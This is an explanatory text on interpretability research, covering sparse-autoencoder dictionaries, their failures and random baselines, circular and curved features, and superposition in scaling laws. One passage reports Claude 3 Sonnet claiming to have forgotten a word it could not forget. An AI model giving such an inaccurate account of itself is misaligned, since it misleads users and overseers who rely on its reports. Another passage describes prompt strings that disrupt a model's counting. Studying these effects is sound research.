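For example, the encoder and decoder could both use the toy models' three directions, which are 120 degrees apart, the first being (1, 0). If all the biases and c are zero, the activation (2, 0) gets strengths of 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder reconstructs it exactly.

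With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. If the first entry's bias is −0.1 instead, its strength falls to 1.9. The squared error is then 0.01 and the penalty 0.38, so the loss is 0.39. Training minimizes the loss, so it makes the strength slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers believe this effect, called *shrinkage*, significantly harms their dictionaries.

### Three dictionaries for one layer

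The researchers trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's width.

| Entries | Inactive throughout 10 million tokens (%) | Entries in use | Entries for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2 | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35 | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65 | 12 million | 11 |

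In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations. Someone interpreting the model's activations with the largest dictionary therefore needs to look at only about one entry in 100,000 for a typical token.

The entries provided information that single neurons did not. For 82 per cent of a random sample of entries, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, also wrote descriptions of 100 random entries and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the entries.

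### From activating texts to steering

The researchers labeled one entry in the largest dictionary as representing the Golden Gate Bridge. When the entry was most active, the text nearly always mentioned the bridge. When it was less active, it also responded to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. To test the label, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 of these activations for relevance, and it rated the strong ones highly consistent with the label.

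The entry also responded to images of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. It was the most active entry, on average, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Greek and Russian.

These tests show that the text is about the bridge when the entry is strongly active, but not that the entry is active whenever a text is about the bridge. The researchers found the second claim harder to test and made only basic checks, such as the one using Wikipedia sentences.

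The researchers then *steered* the model by fixing the entry's strength at an artificial value while the model answered. When they set it to ten times its observed maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is a fairly independent test of the label, because the label came from texts where the entry was active and the steering used prompts where it was not.

A second entry responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in English prose. Raising its strength made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it below zero made the model predict what buggy code would have printed without the bug.

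In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the basic tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries with about 32,000 entries for each of its 32 layers. An entry in layer 18 responded to text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening that entry changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee.

An entry in layer 29 also had a label about coffee, but it responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Another entry, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also responded to photographic exposure.

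Steering these entries changed the same things that activated them, so the fault is most likely in their labels, which a language model wrote after reading sample texts. Ronge and colleagues also found that steering depended on the layer, the context and the strength chosen. Their results show that a label needs checking before anyone relies on it, but they present selected examples rather than an error rate. Their dictionaries also have about a thousandth as many entries as the largest one for Sonnet.

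### What the dictionaries leave out

Anthropic's researchers think they are probably orders of magnitude short of a complete list of features, even for the one layer they studied. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but they found entries for only about 60 per cent of them. A missing entry doesn't prove that the information is missing, because several entries can identify something together. For example, an entry for large cities that are not capitals and an entry for New York State would together pick out New York City.

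More common concepts were more likely to have their own entry in a dictionary. In each dictionary, the chance reached one half at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of entries in use. For an even chance of having its own entry, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion entries in use, 85 times as many as the largest one had. If the training data has to grow in proportion, as the researchers suggest it might, training would take about 7,000 times as much computation, because computation would grow with the square of the number of entries.

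*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) predicts that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) notes that a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. For a layer with a width of 4,096, a dictionary of 34 million entries would have about 275 billion parameters, because each entry needs one direction for reading and another for writing.

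The unexplained part of the activations is also large. If a reconstruction explains 65 per cent of the variance, the typical length of the remainder is √0.35, or 59 per cent, of the activation's typical distance from the mean. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation. Other researchers could predict much of the remainder's direction and length from the original activation with a linear function, so at least part of what the dictionaries miss is systematic.

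The dictionaries also depend on the text used to train them. Kissane and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally lacked good entries for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats had them. The Sonnet dictionaries were trained on text with no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. They also cover only one layer, but the researchers who trained them suspect that the model spreads many features over several layers.

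### Splitting, absorption and different runs

Larger dictionaries add concepts that smaller ones lack. The two larger dictionaries for Sonnet had a group of earthquake entries with no counterpart in the smallest. Larger dictionaries also divide existing entries into narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. The single San Francisco entry in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest, all with similar directions.

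Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault when one feature in a small autoencoder splits into several narrower features in a larger one. The two autoencoders may be describing the same concept at different levels of detail, in which case both could be correct.

*Absorption*, a failure described by David Chanin and colleagues, is harder to defend. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" along a direction g and "is a snake" along a perpendicular direction p, both of length 1. On the word "snake", the activation is g + p. A dictionary with one entry for each direction reconstructs this exactly, at a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary whose snake entry points halfway between g and p also reconstructs it exactly, but it uses only that entry, at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

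For this to work, the entry for "begins with S" must not activate on "snake" but must still activate on other words that begin with S. The encoder can do this by reading from the direction g − p, because (g − p)·(g + p) = 0 while (g − p)·g = 1. The dictionary with the lowest loss therefore has the wrong directions. A researcher who uses the "begins with S" entry as a detector will miss "snake" without any warning, because the reconstruction is perfect.

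In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different entries when they start from different random values. Each run could be finding part of a longer list of real features, but if an entry appears in only one run, its label isn't enough evidence that the feature is real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this instability among the known failures, along with duplicate entries and entries that are never active.

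### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a dictionary's performance depends on learning the right directions. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B (width 2,304), with about 160 entries active per token. In one group, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In a second, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, the encoder's directions stayed random.

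The table gives the results for one common type of sparse autoencoder. The probe scores measure how accurately a classifier can detect a property, such as a text's sentiment, from the best one or five entries. Guessing would score 0.5. For the editing test, the researchers copied some entries' values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French.

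| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe, one entry | Probe, five entries | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Written descriptions of the entries were also almost equally good for the two dictionaries. Using these descriptions, a language model predicted which texts would activate an entry with an accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one that stayed near its random start.

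Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the restricted dictionaries match the trained ones. They repeated the tests on three layers from two models, with three training runs each. The fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probes, and in 20 of 30 for editing. With five entries, the dictionary that stayed near its random start had less than two-thirds of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing.

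A minimum cosine of 0.8 also leaves the dictionary room to learn a good deal about the model's features. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions at this width typically have a cosine of only 0.02.

The dictionary with completely fixed decoder directions, a cleaner comparison, did much worse at editing but almost as well on the one-entry probe. Its encoder still learned when to activate each entry, and among 73,728 entries some will match a given property by chance. So a good score on that probe is weak evidence that a dictionary's entries correspond to the model's own features.

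### Why random directions reconstruct so well

A large random dictionary can reconstruct activations because it contains so many directions. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Subtracting the right multiple of that direction removes 0.09², or 0.8 per cent, of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 160 times leaves about 0.992¹⁶⁰, or 28 per cent, of the squared length. As a rough estimate, 160 well-chosen random directions can therefore explain 70 per cent of the variance even if the activations have no structure.

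The encoder selects all its entries in a single step, so it selects them less well. The dictionaries explained 43 per cent of the variance in Gemma's activations with uniformly random directions, and 57 per cent, the figure in the table, with random directions drawn to match how the activations vary.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each sparse autoencoder the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of sparse autoencoder explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all among the most frequent.

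The fourth type, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each activation. It recovered 43 per cent of the features, and 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common, so the failures are not inevitable. On real activations, however, TopK had no such advantage over its random baselines.

The artificial test may be harsher than the real problem. Typical interference is √(s/d) for s active features in d dimensions, which gives 0.45 for 20 features in 100 dimensions but 0.26 for 160 in 2,304. The test may also be easier in one respect, because its features were independent of one another, unlike real ones.

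### Readable labels from untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of restricting the sparse autoencoders. Across a wide range of Pythia models, dictionaries for randomised transformers often reconstructed activations about as well as dictionaries for trained ones, and their entries had similar interpretability scores.

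A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input, and text contains sparse, nameable properties such as particular words. An entry can therefore have a clear label because of a pattern in the text, even if the model hasn't learned to use that pattern.

According to the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, defenders of sparse autoencoders, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted this result but thought the automated labelling method partly explained it. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2026), Paulo and Belrose similarly argue that the usual score doesn't measure an entry alone, because it also depends on how well a language model describes the entry and then applies the description.

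Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests, and advises against using two of its measures. The others vary more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed, and are worse at distinguishing between dictionaries. If a test barely distinguishes good dictionaries from bad ones, a tie between trained and random dictionaries is weak evidence against the trained ones, and high scores are equally weak evidence in their favour. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

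### Comparison with supervised probes

A researcher who already knows which property to look for can train a probe on labelled examples instead of learning a whole dictionary of features. Anthropic's researchers made simple probes for a few of their features by subtracting the activations for negative examples from those for positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. But they made the probes from only the few examples they had used to find the features, and so little data puts probes at a disadvantage.

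Results with more data are less favourable to dictionaries. Sharkey and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues found one entry that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than the dataset's official labels. But more often, no small set of entries captures the property a researcher wants. In March 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported negative results on practical tasks and gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

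The evidence on steering is mixed. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a later paper that concludes sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

The stronger case for dictionaries is that they can reveal properties nobody thought to look for. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it claimed to have forgotten it, though a transformer cannot do this. Just before this answer, a dictionary entry for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Raising the entry's strength to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. The researchers point out that they might not have thought to train a probe for internal conflict.

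### Readable features and used features

Shi and colleagues separate six claims one can make about a feature. The claims need different kinds of evidence, and a later one doesn't always imply the earlier ones.

| Claim | What it requires | Evidence from sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Represented | Some decoder predicts the feature better than guessing | Many entries respond to a recognisable topic |
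| Accessible | A stated kind of decoder recovers it to a stated accuracy | Good for some properties, but often no small set of entries is enough |
| Identified | The recovered direction is the one that stores the feature | Testable only with known features, where most types recovered under 10 per cent in the more realistic test |
| Functional substitute | The model behaves the same with reconstructed activations | GPT-4 became much worse at predicting text |
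| Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Steering and removal work in selected cases |
| Faithful explanation | The account predicts new effects inside the model and in its behaviour | Some correct predictions, but no complete account of a computation |

The results on random transformers show why we need to test separately whether an entry is readable and whether the model uses it. The most active entries are also not always the ones that matter to the output. In one example, Claude 3 Sonnet had to continue a passage in which John says that he wants to be alone, with "sad" or "happy" as the next word to describe his feeling. The entries for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effect on this choice. The entry for wanting to be alone was also the most active, excluding entries that responded to the start of the text. The next most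 active were entries for "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and for the word "alone", which were less useful for explaining the answer.

The researchers measured these effects by setting each entry's strength to zero and observing how the prediction changed. This is better evidence of ordinary use than steering at ten times the maximum, because it removes something already present. Extreme steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but the model may never use the direction that way. Removal still leaves some doubt, because removing an entry that combines two features would also change the output.

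### When recovery is provable

Good reconstruction cannot show by itself that a dictionary has found the right directions. In the snake example, two dictionaries reconstructed every activation perfectly, and the wrong one had the lower penalty. The problem is even harder when features always occur together in the same proportions, because the activations then contain only one fixed combination of their directions, and no method can work out from those activations how to divide it.

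A method can be proven to recover the true directions under strong enough assumptions about how the activations arise. Shi and colleagues describe such a guarantee by Chen and colleagues for a modified sparse autoencoder, which assumes that the activations follow a specified statistical model. Cui and colleagues found that the best solutions for ordinary sparse autoencoders recover the true features only if the features are extremely sparse. Applying either result to a language model would require evidence that its activations meet the assumptions, or a proof that the result still holds when they are slightly violated.

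Another way to find directions is to choose the inputs. Liu proved that an algorithm can recover the directions vᵢ in a sum of functions σᵢ(vᵢ·x) by observing noisy values of the sum at any x it chooses. This works even if there are more directions than dimensions and the functions differ, as long as the functions meet certain technical conditions. A sparse autoencoder has less information, because it receives only the activations that a sample of text produces.

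## Features that lie on circles and curves

Each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has a single strength, which suits a property that varies only in how strongly it is present, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. A single number cannot show how the days of the week relate to each other, because Saturday is not a stronger version of Friday and Monday comes after Sunday. Placing the days around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, captures these relationships but takes two numbers. A property that a model represents with several coordinates is a *multi-dimensional feature*. If its possible values form a smooth curve or surface, researchers call that shape a *feature manifold*.

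### Telling one feature from two

A location on a map also takes two numbers, but latitude and longitude can count as two separate features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that separates such cases from the days of the week. They call a feature *reducible* if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions. The first condition is that the parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as latitude and longitude might be. The second is that the feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and in some of these cases only a varies while b stays fixed. Dog breeds meet the second condition if each breed has its own direction, because a dog normally has only one breed.

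A circle is irreducible. If a point lies on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin and its first coordinate is 0.6, the second has to be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates are not independent. Rotating the circle doesn't change this. A circle isn't a mixture either, because no straight line passes through more than two of its points.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the two conditions with scores. The first is the information one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation that minimizes it. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the scores were 0.95 bits and 48 per cent. Typical groups of dictionary entries had a lower information score and more points in the band. But 48 per cent is far from zero, so in practice irreducibility is a matter of degree.

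### Circles for days and months

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, because they expected several entries with similar directions to represent a circle together. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility.

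A model might contain a circle without using it, so Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", which amount to addition modulo 7 for days and modulo 12 for months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give.

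In Llama and Mistral, researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the token for a day of the week to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

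The fitted map is a weak point in this test because it used five dimensions of the activations, and with only seven days it could have fitted a circle fairly well to almost any arrangement. But Engels and colleagues repeated the test in Mistral with the plane they had found through the dictionary without using the order of the days. In layer 8, the model then scored the new answer an average of 2.0 points higher than the original, compared with 2.6 points for the fitted circle. The dictionary's plane also worked in layer 6, where the circle fitted to layer 8 had no effect.

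### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes with the number of characters in a line of text, a quantity with about 150 values. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although its input tokens do not come with their lengths. In one prompt, the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so it does not fit and the model should predict a line break instead.

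Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability. When the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count, the 150 averages formed a twisted curve that looked like a corkscrew in its three main dimensions. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the variance. The averages do not lie along a single direction, even though a linear probe could read the count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985.

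Haiku stores the line width on a similar curve, at the token for each line break. Attention heads compare the width with the count. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's activation by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much attention the earlier token receives. In the residual stream, the cosine between the vectors for a count and a width peaks at about 0.25, when the two numbers are equal. The matrices of certain heads, called *boundary heads*, rotate the curves so that the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. These heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

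A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku has several such heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve on which each number of remaining characters has a distinct position. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a token before a line break above a token elsewhere 91 per cent of the time.

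Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the activations. Removing the count's dimensions from one early layer made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Doing this in six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

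The researchers also disrupted the model's line-break prediction by changing only the prompt. The string "@@" marks positions in records of code changes, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. When the researchers inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length, these heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted a break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones were mainly related to code.

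*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* links the counting curve to the ability to break lines by tracking a small transformer as it learns the task. The curve appears abruptly, just as the model's predictions become accurate. Removing the dimensions that represent the count has no effect early in training, but does more and more damage as the curve forms.

### Why a bent curve separates counts better

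Placing 150 counts along a line of limited length puts them close together. If no vector can be longer than 1, the longest possible line runs from −1 to 1, and evenly spaced counts are 2/149, or about 0.013, apart.

Now give each count an angle θ, from 0 for the first to 5 radians for the last, which leaves a gap so that the ends don't meet. On a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 5/149, or 0.034, apart. In six dimensions, the counts can follow the curve

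(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√3.

Every vector on the curve has length 1, but the curve is √((1 + 4 + 9)/3), or 2.16, times as long as the circle over the same change in θ. Neighbouring counts are therefore 0.072 apart, more than five times as far as on the line, so the model can tolerate five times as much noise before it confuses them. Any two counts that differ by at least 24 are still at least 1.4 apart, so bending the curve doesn't bring distant counts together.

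Haiku's curve resembles the one above. A sum of sines and cosines explains at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions. Here too, the cosine between the vectors for two counts becomes negative as the counts get further apart, then positive again, which Gurnee and colleagues call *ringing*. The main difference is that Haiku distinguishes large counts less finely than small ones. Its precision is also limited, since probes after layer 1 had a typical error of five characters.

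Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep the counts further apart, but it would take 150 dimensions instead of six. Using six dimensions rather than one helps the model compute with the count as well as store it. In one dimension, comparing a count i with a width k would be hard because matrices can only rescale a one-dimensional value, so the dot product would be proportional to ik and would keep growing with the count. On a circle, the dot product is cos(θᵢ − θₖ), which peaks when the two angles match, and a rotation can move the peak to any offset.

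Some counts need fewer dimensions. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examines three models and finds that one direction captures more than 90 per cent of the variance for bracket nesting depth and for table column. This may be because these quantities usually take far fewer than 150 values.

### How a dictionary cuts up a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve using a dictionary of 10 million entries. Ten of the entries responded to the character count, each within its own range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three were active at a time, and together the ten could reconstruct the curve with only slight kinks.

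The dictionary therefore preserved the curve, but someone reading its entries would see ten separate features and many interactions between them. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of interpreting these pieces a *complexity tax*. They looked through dozens of entries that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on specially wrapped text. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated part of the study on open models and found that automatic labels often miss an entry's role in counting. But the entries also made the discovery possible. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probes alone and made little progress, partly because they did not know which quantities to look for.

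Sparse autoencoders split curves into pieces because this lowers their training loss. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports training sparse autoencoders on points from a circle, whose entries divided the circle into overlapping arcs. If n entries are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, exactly reconstructing a point midway between two neighboring entries takes a total strength of 1/cos(π/n). This is 1.41 for 4 entries, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. Since the sparsity penalty is proportional to total strength, each additional entry reduces the loss a little.

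Michaud and colleagues worried that a common curve could use up dictionary entries that would otherwise represent rarer features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because most of the entries went to a single curve. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra entries soon stopped helping. They left open whether curves use up entries this way in real models. In Haiku, three dictionaries of different sizes divided the counting curve into similar ranges, so at least this curve does not keep taking up more entries as the dictionary grows.

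Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied more concepts, including ages, temperatures, colours and years, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Ideally, a curve that occupies three dimensions would need only three dictionary entries, each contributing along its whole length. All five types of sparse autoencoder they trained instead spread each curve over many overlapping entries, so the reconstructions kept improving well after the number of entries had passed the number of dimensions. Among the entries for years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years.

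To reassemble a curve, a researcher has to know which entries belong to it. Bhalla and colleagues identified them by looking at which entries tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. They found that this worked better than cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used and which performed poorly. With this method they recovered the curves for temperature and colour without using labels, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still consider it an unreliable workaround, because many entries respond to more than one concept. Their comparison of methods covered only three concepts, with three entries each.

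### Is every feature a direction?

These results contradict the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. If a concept lies on a curve, strengthening a single entry can push the activation off the curve, to a place it would never normally reach. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with individual entries often fails. When they instead moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's outputs changed smoothly.

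Defenders of the linear view can accept circular features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah replied to an early version of the work by Engels and colleagues that the usual definition of linearity combines two ideas. The first is that features have only one dimension, and the second, which he considered much more important, is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle can satisfy the second without the first. Each point on it defines a direction from the origin, and moving outwards along the direction for Tuesday means "more strongly Tuesday". Probes and steering remain valid because one direction is still enough to detect or add a particular value. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the second sense.

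Researchers still disagree about whether the curve or the directions are the better unit of explanation. Olah thought any multi-dimensional feature could probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, but that a curve would be the more natural description if the values between the named points also had meaning, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B and found that the activations for "very late" on a given day shifted towards the next day.

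In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the view that features are single directions. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, and that the combinations vary enough. They prove that any shorter list that describes the activations exactly needs at least 2K directions for some activations. The original list is therefore hard to replace, and dictionaries of different sizes should find many of the same entries. In two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries.

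This is good evidence that dictionaries are more stable than critics had thought, but it doesn't show whether features are directions or curves. Dictionaries of different sizes also divide Haiku's counting curve into similar ranges, so a stable entry may be only a piece of a curve. In addition, Peng and colleagues studied vectors for whole texts, which may be structured differently from the activations inside a language model.

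Nobody has a reliable count of multi-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues found only a few clear examples and could not tell whether others were rare or their method had missed them. Bhalla and colleagues call curves ubiquitous, but they chose concepts that vary continuously and wrote prompts in which little else changed. In such a test, any activation that depends smoothly on a concept such as temperature will trace some curve, so their steering results are better evidence than the shapes.

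In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) searched for multi-dimensional shapes without choosing concepts in advance. In their dictionaries, the strength of an entry is a weighted sum of squared dot products with several directions, so one entry can cover a region in several dimensions. They report that multi-dimensional shapes are very common in language models, and that allowing several directions per entry lowered the reconstruction error, though more flexible entries might fit better anyway. Not all the shapes are curves; one entry, for words related to the United States, forms separate clusters in three dimensions. They also found that autoencoders with different constraints learned different entries but recovered the same subspace, which suggests that groups of directions can be more stable than individual directions.

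## Model width and prediction loss

Overlapping directions make activations harder to interpret, and they should also make a model's predictions worse, because interference disturbs its readouts. Typical overlap shrinks as a layer gets wider, which could explain part of a *scaling law*, the pattern in which a model's loss falls as a power of its size. The *loss* is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Engineers use scaling laws to plan training, but researchers disagree about why they hold.

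In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed that interference accounts for the part of the loss that depends on width. Their theory predicts that this part is proportional to 1/d for a wide range of data. An older theory derives the scaling law from the intrinsic dimension of the data instead.

### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses n feature strengths into d numbers and restores them with a ReLU. They made some features active more often than others and controlled superposition through weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored few features, in separate directions. With negative weight decay, which makes weights grow, it stored all of them in overlapping directions.

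In the limit of weak superposition, a network of width d stores only the d most common features. Each missing feature causes an error whenever it is active, so the loss is proportional to the sum of pᵢ over all i greater than d, where pᵢ is the probability that the i-th most common feature is active. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this sum falls as 1/d^(α−1). For α = 1.5, doubling the width removes 29 per cent of the loss. If pᵢ falls exponentially with i, the loss falls exponentially with d rather than as a power law.

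Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, with α about 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that stored only the 768 most common would miss 37 per cent of the tokens in a text. Doubling the width to 1,536 would lower this only to 31 per cent. Under weak superposition, loss should therefore fall slowly as width increases if the features are tokens.

In strong superposition, the toy network stores every feature, and its loss falls roughly as 1/d, where d is the network's width. This holds whether the feature frequencies follow a power law, an exponential or a straight line, as long as they are not too uneven.

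### Where the 1/d comes from

The squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/d, and the interference from different features is as often positive as negative, so on average only the squares add up. If s features are active and their squared strengths average q, the squared interference on another feature averages

sq/d.

Doubling the width therefore halves it.

A bias and a ReLU reduce the error without changing its dependence on width, as the analysis in *Emergent phases of superposition* shows. To silence nearly all the inactive features, the bias has to be about −√(2 ln(n/s)) times the typical interference, √(sq/d). As in the pentagon, longer directions can't fully make up for this bias when features vary in strength. The total squared error that remains is about

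2σ²s² ln(n/s)/d,

where σ² is the variance of the strengths of active features.

The rule fails if the network is too narrow. Below a width of the order of s ln(n/s), storing every feature causes more error than leaving some out, and the loss depends only weakly on width. For n = 10,000 features with s = 50 active, this threshold is around 265, up to a constant factor. *Emergent phases of superposition* cites Sarkar and Deka's evidence from language models. They trained narrow models to imitate a larger one and found that the loss would not fall past a certain level when the width was below a similar threshold. Once the width reaches the number of features, they no longer have to overlap, so the loss should then fall faster than 1/d.

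The rule also fails when frequencies are very uneven, because common features then take up more of the space. Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that in this case the loss depends on the features ranked below d²/2. For power-law frequencies, that would give an exponent of 2(α − 1), which exceeds 1 when α is above 1.5. For token frequencies, α is well below 1.5.

### The test on open models

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four families of open models (OPT, Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia), using text from WikiText, C4, the Pile and Bookcorpus. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. They concluded that these models are in strong superposition, perhaps because predicting a token requires far fewer tokens than the vocabulary contains.

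The part of the loss that depends on the model width d fell as 1/d^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Doubling the width therefore removes 47 per cent of this part, compared with 50 per cent under an exact 1/d rule.

The effect on the total loss is much smaller. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, write the loss as

a/d + b/ℓ + c/T^(1/3) + L₀,

where ℓ is the number of layers, T is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the unpredictability of the text itself. The constants a, b and c depend on the data and the architecture. According to this formula, a model that makes the best use of its computation owes a third of its reducible loss to width, a sixth to depth and half to limited training. Doubling its width alone would therefore remove about a sixth of the reducible loss, while roughly quadrupling the number of parameters.

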